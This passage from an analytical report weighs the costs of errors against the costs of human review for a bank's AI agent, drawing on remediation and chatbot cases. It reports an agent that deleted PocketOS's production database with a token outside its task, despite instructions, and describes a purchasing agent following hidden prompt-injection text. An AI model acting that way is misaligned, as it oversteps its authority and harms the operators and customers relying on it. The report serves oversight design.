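Administration would be much smaller relative to compensation in the British motor finance scheme than in the fee-letter example. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) estimates £7.5 billion in compensation and £1.6 billion in other costs, or about 21 pence of administration for every pound paid out. In the fee-letter example, the bank spends $225,000 on the look-back and handling, and customers receive $49,500. The British payments average £829, and 12.1 million of about 31.1 million agreements qualify, so lenders search through fewer good agreements to find each bad one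 and pay far more when they do.

The FCA also estimates that if lenders waited for borrowers to complain individually, their costs other than compensation would be about £8 billion, mostly in ombudsman fees. On these figures, an organised search is much cheaper than dealing with the same errors one complaint at a time. The FCA has an interest in that comparison because it is defending the scheme in court.

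None of these figures is final. According to the FCA's *PS26/3* (2026), a tribunal suspended parts of the scheme in July 2026. Legal 500's *Motor Finance Update* (2026) reports that the tribunal will hear challenges from three lenders and a consumer group in February and March 2027.

The FCA has found an error in its own compensation formula. Auto Express's *£10 error could delay car finance scandal compensation for millions of drivers* quotes the FCA's estimate that the average effect is less than £10 an agreement. But lenders have already written to tell people they don't qualify, and the consumer group says the FCA has not explained whether lenders must revisit those letters. A bank that recalculates thousands of refunds could make the same kind of mistake, so it should test the calculation on a small group before paying everyone.

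### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far the cost of correcting an error can exceed the original payments. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated calculations to claim that people on welfare had been overpaid. According to The Conversation, the scheme unlawfully apportioned annual income records from the tax office. The calculations followed a fixed rule and were not AI in the current sense.

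The rule gave wrong results for people whose earnings varied. Suppose someone claimed benefits for half a year while earning nothing, then found work and earned A$26,000 in the other half. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have had an income while claiming benefits. An employee who checked the arithmetic on each debt notice would have found no error, because the fault was in the method. Someone needed to check the method against the law before the scheme began.

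Reuters (2025) reports that the government pursued hundreds of thousands of people under the robodebt scheme. It agreed in November 2020 to repay A$751 million that it had unlawfully collected, with A$112 million in interest. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) puts the 2020 settlement at more than A$1.8 billion. The larger figure probably includes debts that the government cancelled before people had paid them.

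After a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, and the Federal Court approved the payment in June 2026. With the interest, this comes to A$587 million, or 78 cents for every dollar the government had refunded. An estimate made in 2019 that counted only refunds would have left out this whole amount.

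Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* adds A$13.5 million for the claimants' legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the new payments. People can choose between a fixed payment, due by March 2027, and an individual assessment, for which payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the first class action began. Assessing each person's harm takes far longer than refunding a known sum, so a bank that expects its errors to cause more than financial loss should use a much higher estimate of handling costs.

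The government could cancel Robodebt's debts and return the money, but it could not undo the scheme's effects on people, which the royal commission found included several suicides. Although the government had records of whom it had pursued, people still had to register for the new settlement, and anyone who missed the final deadline in May 2026 will receive nothing from it.

### Deloitte's partial refund

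The formulas work less well for a single expensive document. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the IT system that automates welfare penalties. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance. Before Deloitte issued the report, its staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case about Robodebt and to complete and format the citations. Reviewers corrected some of the AI's errors and missed others. A welfare academic contacted a newspaper journalist, who asked on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, about four sources that appeared to be wrong. DEWR forwarded the enquiry to Deloitte.

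Deloitte then rechecked the whole report and found more errors, but this did not produce a final text. The department published a corrected version in October 2025, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that another version, with further corrections, replaced it in February 2026. It is unclear from the notice whether AI had caused those errors too.

CFO Dive quotes a department spokesperson putting the refund at more than A$97,000, and the Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) gives the exact sum as A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the contract. The department said the substance of the review had survived, which may explain why it did not recover more. The refund understates what Deloitte spent because it leaves out staff time for the recheck and corrections.

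In this case, the cost depended mainly on what the client had paid and how much of the work it could still use. A company can learn very little about it from the number of actions a day and the error rate. It can estimate the loss by working out what share of the fee it would have to return. It should also assume that an outsider may find the error first. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department in October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", whereas the September letter had described a review that took place but missed errors.

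### A deleted database

PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane, provides software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's main database. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Crane described the incident the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

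The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that a login credential did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that PocketOS had created to manage web addresses but that also allowed the holder to delete data. The agent used the token to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The command deleted the database in nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

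More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving at rental offices to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reported that the company had recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's confirmation on 27 April. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made its ordinary backups look unavailable. The recovery did not make up for the Saturday the rental firms had lost or the time PocketOS had spent rebuilding records.

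PocketOS could not have known in advance that the deletion was reversible. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another Railway customer reported losing a volume to the same command 11 days earlier, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database, rather than the whole volume, asked for the same recovery as PocketOS, and Railway answered that its safeguards covered a different situation. An organisation should therefore test whether it can restore its data after each kind of deletion before it calls that deletion reversible.

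Railway's website had already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could cancel them. The agent's command bypassed this delay, and Railway has since applied the delay to such commands too. A delay is an easy way to make an action reversible without requiring anyone to approve it. It also depends less on the agent's behaviour than written instructions do, because the agent sent the command despite being instructed not to run destructive commands unless the user asked.

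Delaying a deletion helps only if someone notices the error before the delay ends. The bank's agent deletes customers' uploaded documents after each dispute. If the bank takes 45 days to discover that the agent has been refusing valid claims, a 48-hour delay before deletion will not save the documents the bank needs for the look-back. The bank would have to keep the documents for longer than it expects an error to go unnoticed.

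## Turning the three answers into a rule

The bank has three different kinds of answer: whether a disclosure duty applies to an error, how likely a lawsuit is, and how much remediation would cost. It has to combine them into one decision for each type of action. It can require approval whenever any answer is "yes" (a veto rule), add the answers up as points (a weighted score), or convert them into money and compare the total with the cost of checking (an expected-cost test).

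### The veto rule

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, defines a veto rule mathematically. The organisation lists the conditions that must hold before an AI system may act, such as sufficient evidence or proper authority. Each condition C either holds (1) or fails (0), and the system may act only if all of them hold:

allow the action only if C₁ = C₂ = … = Cₙ = 1

The bank could turn each of its three questions into a condition that must hold before the system acts on its own, such as "a wrong output would not have to be reported". If the answer to any question is "yes", that condition fails. The system then waits, asks for more information or passes the decision to a person, and it cannot take the action until a person approves it.

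Lavi imagines an online platform whose software proposes to disable a user's account. Automated flags, a resemblance to known abuse, earlier suspicious activity and the model's high confidence all count against the user. But the system has not verified the context. Someone may have hijacked the user's device, or a group may have reported the user in bad faith. Under a veto rule, the missing check stops the suspension, however strong the other signals are.

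A veto rule is easy to explain and audit because the log can record which condition failed. It also doesn't need probabilities, which a bank may not have for a new agent.

The rule's main weakness is that, read literally, it would require approval for nearly everything, because almost any output could lead to a lawsuit and every error costs something to correct. If the bank sends 500 refusal letters a day and each takes ten minutes to check properly, the checks take 83 hours, which is full-time work for about 11 employees. If it also sends 5,000 routine messages a day and each takes a minute to check, it needs another 11.

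The extra approvals may also make the important ones less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests accumulate. In that model, a rule that sends the reviewer hundreds of harmless reminders makes them more likely to approve a harmful letter. The paper proposes making the threshold for involving a person depend on the reviewer's workload.

Huang and Zhou call the problem "approval fatigue", and their approval gate reduces it by automatically allowing low-risk actions. The gate applies prohibitions first, so it rejects a $20 payment to a blocked recipient even if the low-risk list allows all payments under $100.

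The bank can also write narrower vetoes. "Could the error lead to a lawsuit?" might become "Could a single error cost more than $5,000 in claims and penalties?" Lavi leaves the choice of conditions to each organisation, and the veto rule provides no basis for choosing a limit of $5,000 over $500. To choose sensibly, the bank has to compare the cost of errors with the cost of checking.

### The weighted score

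A weighted score avoids all-or-nothing answers. Suppose the bank rates each answer from 0 to 10, multiplies it by a weight, and requires approval if the total is 5 or more. It compares two errors:

| Question | Weight | A wrongly refused refund | A letter containing a stranger's account details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| Litigation | 0.3 | 6 | 3 |
| Remediation | 0.4 | 8 | 2 |
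| Total | | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The wrong refusal passes the threshold but the privacy breach does not, even though the breach is the one the bank might have to report after a single error. The breach has the maximum score for reporting, but its low scores for litigation and remediation bring down the average.

Lavi proves that this can happen whenever an organisation treats a condition as essential but lets other signals compensate for it. He adds that changing the weights cannot repair a score unless the change turns it into a set of hard conditions. For example, if the bank raised the weight for reporting to 0.5, a 10 for reporting would reach the threshold by itself, and the privacy breach would always require approval. A score can therefore work as a veto, but the bank must first decide which risks should require approval however low the other ratings are.

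Points also hide the size of a loss, because on a scale that stops at 10, a $1 million error may score the same as a $100 million one. Scores are more useful for ranking. If 800 letters qualify for approval and the employees can check only 500, scores give them an order to work in. Scores can also help identify an action that falls just below every veto threshold but is worrying on all three counts.

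### Thresholds that rise with severity

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, combine essential conditions with a threshold that depends on the stakes. Their term "delegation envelope" means the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action belongs in the envelope if the agent has understood the task, relied on acceptable evidence, followed a permitted method and had the authority to act. Software often can't establish these conditions with certainty, so the rule requires a minimum probability that all four are met, and raises that minimum for more severe actions.

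Suppose each condition has a 99 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold is 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent. A bank that required 95 per cent for a small refund and 99 per cent for closing an account would let the agent pay the refund but not close the account.

Armesto and Kolb's example is an agent that rebooks business travel. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must ask a person about an international trip, a visa problem or a larger fare increase.

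They don't specify how fast the required probability should rise, and their paper is a conceptual proposal without test results. One way to set the probability is the formula in *Act or Escalate?*, which compares the cost of human labour with the cost of an error. If a check costs $6 and an error costs $360, the agent should be at least 98.3 per cent likely to be right before it acts alone. If an error costs $6,000, the figure rises to 99.9 per cent. But the formula leaves out human mistakes, so the bank needs one that allows for errors the person misses.

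### The expected-cost test

If nobody approves the letters, the bank bears the full exposure of every wrong one. If an employee approves each letter, the bank pays for every review and still bears the exposure of the errors that the employee misses. The expected costs per letter are:

cost without approval = error rate × exposure

cost with approval = review cost + error rate × (1 − catch rate) × exposure

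Subtracting one from the other shows that approval is cheaper when:

error rate × catch rate × exposure > review cost

Dividing both sides by the error rate and the catch rate gives the break-even exposure, above which approving every item saves more than it costs:

break-even exposure = review cost ÷ (error rate × catch rate)

Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to open the account, check the fee and the reasons given, and grant the refund if the agent was wrong. This check costs $6, twice as much as the five-minute one in the Hand formula example. If 4 per cent of letters are wrong and employees catch 70 per cent of those, the break-even exposure is $6 ÷ (0.04 × 0.7), or $214.

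The bank has already estimated remediation at $305 per wrong letter, including the look-back. It adds $40 for litigation, from a 2 per cent chance of a claim that costs $2,000, and $15 for reporting, from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a process that costs $15,000. All these figures are invented. The table also shows the results if the agent improves and only 1 per cent of its letters are wrong.

| | 4 per cent wrong | 1 per cent wrong |
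|---|---|---|
| Remediation per wrong letter | $305 | $755 |
| Expected litigation | $40 | $40 |
| Expected reporting | $15 | $15 |
| Exposure | $360 | $810 |
| Break-even exposure | $214 | $857 |
| Expected saving per letter reviewed | $10.08 | $5.67 |
| Cost of the review | $6.00 | $6.00 |

At a 4 per cent error rate, approval pays because reviewing all 500 letters costs $3,000 a day and saves an expected $5,040. At 1 per cent, approval costs slightly more than it saves. Although the error rate is three-quarters lower, the saving falls by less than half because each wrong letter now costs more to find.

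Before giving up on approval at the lower error rate, the bank should consider a quicker check. A $3 check that caught only half of the wrong letters would save $4.05 per letter, which is more than it costs.

Under the test, a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 million loss adds $1,000 to exposure, however small the other costs are. The bank also has to count every approval a case needs. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates oversight cost per case by adding the extra cost of human review each time a case reaches a step that requires it. If one letter in five comes back for a second approval after a correction, the bank pays $7.20 per letter instead of $6, which is still less than the $10.08 it saves.

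### How far to trust the result

An expected-cost test can give a precise answer from poor estimates. The saving of $10.08 is the product of three numbers, so mistakes in them multiply. If the bank's estimates of the error rate, the catch rate and the exposure are each 25% too high, the true saving is only $5.16, which is less than the approval costs.

The largest uncertainty in this example is the look-back. It accounts for $150 of the $360 exposure, and the formula reduces it in proportion to the number of wrong letters. In practice, the bank either has to recheck its old letters or it doesn't. If approval makes the look-back unnecessary, it saves $11.88 per letter. If the wrong letters that reviewers miss force the bank to do the look-back anyway, approval saves $5.88 per letter, slightly less than it costs.

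The share of cases that need human review also depends heavily on how well reviewers are expected to perform. *READY or Not* (2026) examines 496 policies for deciding which of an agent's cases go to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 per cent raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points, to 76 per cent. Under the lower assumption, 311 of the policies sent every case to a person. Because the success rates were assumed, these results don't show how well people actually review.

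The bank should therefore calculate the saving with low, middle and high estimates of the exposure. It only needs to know whether the exposure is above or below the break-even figure. For refusal letters, $5,000 is clearly above that figure and $5 is clearly below it. If the estimate is between about $150 and $500, the answer is uncertain, and the bank should collect better figures before deciding whether to hire 11 reviewers.

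### Approval compared with sample review

The break-even formula compares approval with doing nothing, but the bank can also check a sample. Reviewing 25 of the 500 letters each day costs $150 at $6 a letter, against $3,000 for reviewing all of them. The chance that a reviewer catches at least one wrong letter in five days is:

1 − (1 − 0.04 × 0.7)¹²⁵ = 97 per cent

The exponent is the number of letters in five daily samples. The calculation assumes the errors are spread randomly among the letters and that the reviewer can recognise them. A reviewer who uses the same outdated fee schedule as the agent will catch none of them, whether the sample contains 25 letters or all 500.

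Catching a single error is very useful if it reveals a fault that affects many letters. Suppose the agent starts to misread one kind of fee, which makes 4 per cent of its letters wrong until the bank corrects the fault. The table compares the costs over 45 days.

| | Cost of checking | Wrong letters sent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, fault found after 45 days | Nothing | 900 | $324,000 |
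| Sample review, fault found after 5 days | $6,750 | 100 | $42,750 |
| Approval of every letter | $135,000 | A few, before the bank corrects the fault | More than $135,000 |

Sample review is much cheaper here, because most of the benefit comes from finding and correcting the fault. Approving every letter would find it sooner, probably on the first day, but the bank would pay for 500 reviews a day before the fault appeared and after somebody corrected it.

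The comparison changes if the errors have nothing in common. The agent might overlook a date in one letter and misunderstand a complaint in the next. Of the 20 wrong letters a day, someone reviewing the sample would catch fewer than one on average, and correcting it wouldn't prevent the next error. Reviewers who checked every letter before it was sent would stop about 14. At the $360 exposure, the bank would be $2,040 a day better off after paying for the reviews.

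Approval is also the better choice if a single error is intolerable. If an agent is approving lethal doses, for example, a 97 per cent chance of discovering this within five days is inadequate because patients could die in the meantime.

A bank won't know which kind of error a new agent makes. It could have employees approve every letter for ten working days and record the cause of each rejection. This would cost $30,000, and with a 4 per cent error rate the employees would catch about 140 of 200 wrong letters. If most of the rejections came from a few faults, the bank could correct those faults and switch to sample review. If nearly every rejection had a different cause, the bank would have reason to keep requiring approval.

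### How much to review when errors spread

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use a mathematical model to find the best share of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed. In the model, unreviewed errors do more harm when many other actions also go unreviewed, because one error can feed into the next. If *a* is the share of actions without review, the expected cost per action is:

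cost = review cost × (1 − *a*) + harm × *a* × (1 + *βa*)

Here "harm" is the expected harm from one unreviewed action before errors spread, and *β* measures how strongly they spread. If *β* is zero, the answer is all or nothing: review everything if the harm exceeds the review cost, and otherwise nothing. If errors do spread, the cheapest share can lie in between:

best *a* = (review cost − harm) ÷ (2 × *β* × harm)

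The result applies when it lies between 0 and 1. With *β* at 1.5, an agent whose harm per action is 30 per cent of the review cost should take 78 per cent of its actions without review. (The book gives 78 per cent for harm of "a third" of the review cost, but the formula gives 67 per cent for a third.) If the harm is 80 per cent of the review cost, the agent should take only 8 per cent of its actions without review. If the harm exceeds the review cost, a person should review every action.

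An unreviewed refusal letter has an expected harm of 4 per cent of $360, or $14.40, so under the model the bank should review all of them. The same is true at the 1 per cent error rate, where the expected harm is $8.10, even though approval narrowly fails the break-even test at that rate. The results differ because the model assumes that reviewers catch every error. The model also omits the main benefit of sampling, which is that a reviewer can find a shared fault and have it corrected.

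Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action or the rate at which errors spread, so the percentages only illustrate how the answer changes with the stakes. Their model also limits the choice of *a* in two ways. The AI must have no autonomy over actions that the law reserves for people, regardless of cost, and the organisation can't require more reviews than its staff can do. The model produces a separate level of autonomy for each type of action.

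The break-even formula is a safer guide than the ceiling on spending that the book also suggests. The ceiling comes from a result in information security, published by Gordon and Loeb in 2002, which implies that an organisation should spend no more than about 37 per cent of an expected loss on preventing it. The bank would exceed that ceiling, because $6 is 42 per cent of $14.40, yet on its figures approval still pays for itself because it prevents 70 per cent of the loss. The ceiling depends on assumptions about how quickly extra spending stops helping, which may not fit a check that the bank must either buy whole or do without.

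### What oversight costs in practice

The 70 to 75 per cent figure for human oversight cited earlier comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026). It is a share of a banking customer-service agent's variable running costs, which rise with use, so it leaves out fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. McKinsey says it has often seen this share but doesn't say how many banks it looked at or what method it used.

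For a related task, opening accounts for new customers, McKinsey would expect risk and business experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's runs. If both figures applied to the same agent, having people approve every run instead of reviewing 15 per cent would multiply its variable costs by about five.

A bank isn't necessarily overspending on oversight just because it makes up a large share of the total cost. If an agent uses 10 cents of computing on a case, 30 cents of human time makes up 75 per cent of the total. In McKinsey's illustration of a customer opening an account, the full cost per customer falls from about $50–$150 to about $10–$30, even with two to four teams of people providing oversight. The bank should compare the cost of each check with the errors it prevents.

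Pan proposes in The Business Times that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. He allows that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if the person rarely intervenes. That is reasonable where a law or regulator requires the check. Without such a requirement, a checkpoint that never changes anything either guards against a very rare error or isn't working, and the bank should find out which.

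### Cheaper ways to limit an error

A bank can often reduce exposure without paying a person to read every output.

A spending cap limits the loss from one action, but not the total loss from many. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose purchasing agent may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival as unavailable, and the agent obeys. Before the monthly review, it places 40 orders at 20 per cent above the market price, none of which needs to exceed the cap. A daily or monthly total would have limited the damage. Armesto and Kolb similarly point out that each step in a sequence can be acceptable while the whole is not. For example, an institution might let an employee draft a payment instruction or approve one, but not do both for the same payment.

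**Delayed sending.** A delay makes sample review more useful, because the bank can stop the rest of the batch if it finds an error. Suppose it holds each day's 500 letters until the next morning and checks a sample first. If 4 per cent are wrong, a sample of 25 has only a 51 per cent chance of revealing an error before any letter leaves. A sample of 106 has a 95 per cent chance and costs $636, about a fifth of the cost of approving every letter. If the bank finds an error but can't tell which other letters share the fault, it has to check the whole batch. The delay must also leave enough time to meet any legal deadline for replying.

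In a **two-step commitment**, the agent takes a step that is easy to cancel, and a person or a later check makes it final. Armesto and Kolb's travel agent may reserve a fare but not buy the ticket, and it releases the reservation if it can't get a decision. The bank's agent could credit a refund provisionally and tell the customer that an employee will confirm it. Two-step commitment doesn't suit refusals, because a customer may still give up after a provisional one.

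A second AI model can check the agent's work for a few cents. If it costs 5 cents a letter and catches only a fifth of the errors, its break-even exposure is $6.25, so it easily pays for itself. But it may miss the hardest errors. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports a test in which one model answered 1,676 difficult questions about financial tables and another verified the answers. Extra rounds of revision did not reliably produce correct answers, and errors could remain even when the verifier was highly confident. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for a person where a single error is intolerable.

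The bank should install the cheap software checks first and then recalculate the break-even exposure, because approval can't prevent errors that the software has already removed. If the second model removes mostly obvious errors, employees will also catch a smaller share of those that remain.

### A combined rule

Each form of rule suits part of the decision. The bank can combine them as follows:

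1. **Apply the vetoes.** Block actions that the agent should never take. Require approval if the law reserves the decision for a person, or if a single error would be intolerable and no software check can reliably prevent it.
2. **Apply the break-even test to everything else.** If exposure is clearly above the break-even figure, require approval, unless the errors share causes that sample review would find in time.
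3. **Review a sample of the remaining actions.** Give the reviewer the authority to stop the agent, and use the results to update the error rate.

The veto list has to be short, or it will again require too many approvals. For example, a refusal letter sent to the wrong address could be a reportable breach, but that isn't a reason for the bank to have a person read every letter. Software can compare the address with the one on the account before sending, so that the veto applies only to letters that fail the comparison.

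The next table applies the rule to some of the bank's actions. All the estimates are invented, and all except the figures for refusal letters are new.

| Action | Break-even exposure | Estimated exposure | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing an employee in California mainly because of a software score | Not needed | Not needed | Approval, because the law requires it from July 2027 |
| Closing a checking account | $1,250 ($30 a review, 3 per cent wrong, 80 per cent caught) | $2,500 | Approval |
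| Refusing a fee refund | $214 | $360 | Approval at first, then sample review if the errors share causes |
| Crediting a refund of up to $100 | $429 ($6 a review, 2 per cent wrong, 70 per cent caught) | $60 | Daily cap and sample review |
| Sending an appointment reminder | $222 ($1 a review, 0.5 per cent wrong, 90 per cent caught) | $2 | Small sample |

Software can enforce different rules for different actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, notes that an organisation can set the level of autonomy for each task and tool.

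The bank also needs a way to move an action from approval to sample review. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) proposes doing this after enough consecutive approvals, with any rejection resetting the count to zero. It estimates that a person would have to review about 202 actions before an agent could edit documentation on its own, and about 965 before it could change business logic. Irreversible actions would never qualify, because a good record doesn't make them reversible.

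This method needs care when volumes are high, because an agent that makes many errors can soon get a long run of approvals by luck. Suppose the bank requires 100 approvals in a row. If employees reject one letter in a hundred, the agent will need about 173 reviews on average to reach the target. If they reject four in a hundred, it will need about 1,460, which takes only about three days at 500 letters a day. The bank would do better to measure the error rate over a fixed number of letters and have a second employee recheck some of the approved ones, because a run without rejections may only mean that the first reviewer is no longer checking the letters carefully.

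Sample sizes should change too. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) calculates how long each step of a workflow can safely run without human review and recommends more frequent checks for steps whose performance drifts. The bank should therefore take larger samples after it changes the model or the fee schedule, since either change could introduce a new fault into hundreds of letters a day.

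## Serious errors that the three questions miss

The main objection to the three questions is that a wrong output can cause someone to lose a job or a home at no cost to the organisation. Exposure leaves out such losses, so the break-even test would let the output through without a check.

### How harm and exposure come apart

In the earlier calculation, a wrong refusal letter had an exposure of $360, of which $305 was remediation. That figure assumes that the bank discovers the error. Suppose most customers believe the letters, and the bank has only a one-in-ten chance of finding out. If it weights remediation by that chance, the $305 becomes $30.50 and the exposure falls to $85.50, far below the break-even figure of $214. The customers have still lost $35 each. Errors that nobody notices therefore get the least protection, which gives the bank another reason not to look for reportable errors.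 The bank can reduce this problem by estimating remediation as if the error had already been discovered.

Other customers notice the error but lack the time or money to contest it, as the low appeal rate alleged against UnitedHealth may illustrate. The bank's account agreement could discourage them further by sending every dispute to private arbitration. The chance of a successful claim might then drop from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would cut the expected litigation cost from $40 to $10 a letter. A cap on customers' damages would also lower the bank's exposure, though the letters would contain the same errors.

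The cap in an AI supplier's contract, by contrast, leaves more of the loss with the bank but doesn't reduce what a customer can claim. As an opinion piece in Observer points out, the customer never signed that contract.

Some losses are too small for anyone to sue over but large in total. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required businesses to let customers cancel a subscription by the same method they used to sign up. Novak (2026), in *Mamdani’s New Website Lets You Report Businesses That Violate Click-to-Cancel Rule*, reports that fines start at $525, plus refunds, and that the mayor's office expects the rule to save residents up to $162.5 million a year, or about $19 for each of the city's roughly 8.5 million people. The rule isn't about AI, and the estimate comes from the office that promoted it. But a gym that calculated its legal exposure in September would have got a much lower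 figure than in October, even though the harm to its members was the same.

The city may regulate chatbots next. On 20 October it proposed a rule that would require businesses to disclose automated customer service and offer a person instead. According to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, the systems would also have to avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect answers. Legislators can also reduce exposure. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, note that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove some claims. An approval rule based only on exposure loosens when lawmakers drop a law like that, even though the errors do as much damage as before.

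### The MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, and landlords that they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. When Offenhartz tested it for *New York City’s AI chatbot* (2024), it answered that an employer could legally fire a worker who complained about sexual harassment. These answers could do the most harm to waiters, tenants and employees who had never used the chatbot.

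The city would have had little or nothing to report, because the answers leaked no personal data and misstated no accounts. City agencies do report the algorithmic tools they use, but that inventory does not cover the tools' errors.

A lawsuit against the city would probably have failed too. CityLand's *Municipal Liability*, an article by the head of the city's tort division, explains that someone who sues over a public function must first show that the city owed them a "special duty" personally. They can do this by showing that the city voluntarily took on a duty to them and that they justifiably relied on it. A restaurant owner could try this argument, but a waiter who never saw the answer could hardly claim to have relied on it. Even if a special duty exists, the city is immune for decisions in which it exercised discretion.

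This protection can apply even when the harm is serious. Lumen Learning's *SOVEREIGN IMMUNITY* summarises *McLean v City of New York* (2009), in which a small child was injured at a family day care home. The mother had no claim against the city, even though it had renewed the home's registration despite substantiated complaints and had included the home on a list of registered providers.

A business owner who followed the chatbot's advice could also have faced a penalty. In the New York Appellate Division's *Matter of Atlantic States Legal Found., Inc* (2014), an environmental group said a state official had told it that it had four months to challenge a permit, when the legal limit was 30 days. The official denied saying this, and the court held that the alleged statement was at best "erroneous advice", which did not stop the agency from enforcing the deadline. The court allowed exceptions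 for fraud, misrepresentation or similar misconduct, if the person reasonably relied on the statement. New York Appellate Digest's *Promise Made or Advice Given by a Municipal Employee* (2015) describes a similar rule for cities. The waiter could sue the restaurant for the tips, but that would not add to the city's exposure.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) quotes the city's small business commissioner as saying of the Air Canada chatbot case, "That can't happen to government." He was talking about losing the public's trust, but it is also true that a government would rarely have to pay damages for its chatbot's wrong answers, as Air Canada did.

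The answer to the remediation question depends on what counts as remediation. The city could correct an answer and strengthen the disclaimer cheaply, and it did some of both. Repairing the harm would have been extremely expensive, because the city would have had to find every owner who had acted on a wrong answer and every worker who had lost money as a result. But there is no sign that anyone required the city to attempt this, so it adds nothing to the city's exposure.

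The chatbot therefore has low exposure on all three questions, and later events support this. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* notes that the chatbot never led to a court case. The city kept it online for 22 months after the first report. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a new mayor then removed it to save money, after saying it cost around half a million dollars.

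Human approval was practical, at least by the end. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) counts more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or about 35 a day. At ten minutes each, checking the answers would have taken about six hours a day. But approval would have ended instant replies, as it would have for Air Canada's chatbot. Preset answers on tips, dismissals and vouchers would therefore have been a better remedy. Offenhartz quotes Los Angeles's chief information officer as saying that the city closely curated its chatbots' content and did not use large language models for them.

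### High exposure and little harm

The three questions can also flag minor errors, which leads to too much approval. Suppose the bank's agent refunds a disputed debit payment in full but sends the required notice of the result a few days late. The customer has lost nothing, yet a successful claim can cost the bank $100 to $1,000 plus legal fees. The bank's lawyers might respond by requiring approval for every refund. If approval takes two days, 150 customers a day wait two days longer for their money, and some may overdraw their accounts. The delay could also cause the late notices that the lawyers wanted to prevent.

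MyCity's childcare portal shows how legal caution can slow a service down. The city's technology office left out automatic checks of household income and children's ages because a state rule reserves eligibility decisions for social services departments. According to the New York City Comptroller, families had submitted 140,760 applications by October 2025, and 46 per cent were ineligible. The auditors agreed that the software could not reject anyone, but argued that it could warn people before they applied. The office replied that the state allows exceptions, such as those for homeless families and children with special needs. This concern is fair, because a warning that omitted them might put off families who qualify. Listing the exceptions would reduce that risk, and the warning could still save ineligible families from waiting for a refusal.

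The bank can allow for this by adding the customer's cost of waiting to the cost of review:

break-even exposure = (review cost + cost of delay) ÷ (error rate × catch rate)

If a delayed refund costs the average customer $2, the break-even exposure for refunds rises from $429 to $571.

### In defence of legal exposure

Defenders of the three questions can reply that an auditor can check legal exposure against written sources, and that the legal department already has the job of keeping the estimate current. Often no department has that job for harm, so the estimate is likely to come from the team that runs the system, which has a reason to choose a low figure.

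MyCity supports this reply. The technology office said the chatbot was more than 95 per cent accurate. The auditors found that the office had divided by the number of recorded answers instead of the number of questions asked, and that the correct range for August 2025 was 84.8 to 92.7 per cent. The office also put negative feedback at about 2.25 per cent of responses. In July and August, 70 users rated an answer and 50 disliked it, which is 71 per cent of the ratings but only about 2 per cent of the questions. Neither percentage shows how often the chatbot was wrong, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating. None of the figures distinguishes a wrong answer about bin collection from one about firing a worker.

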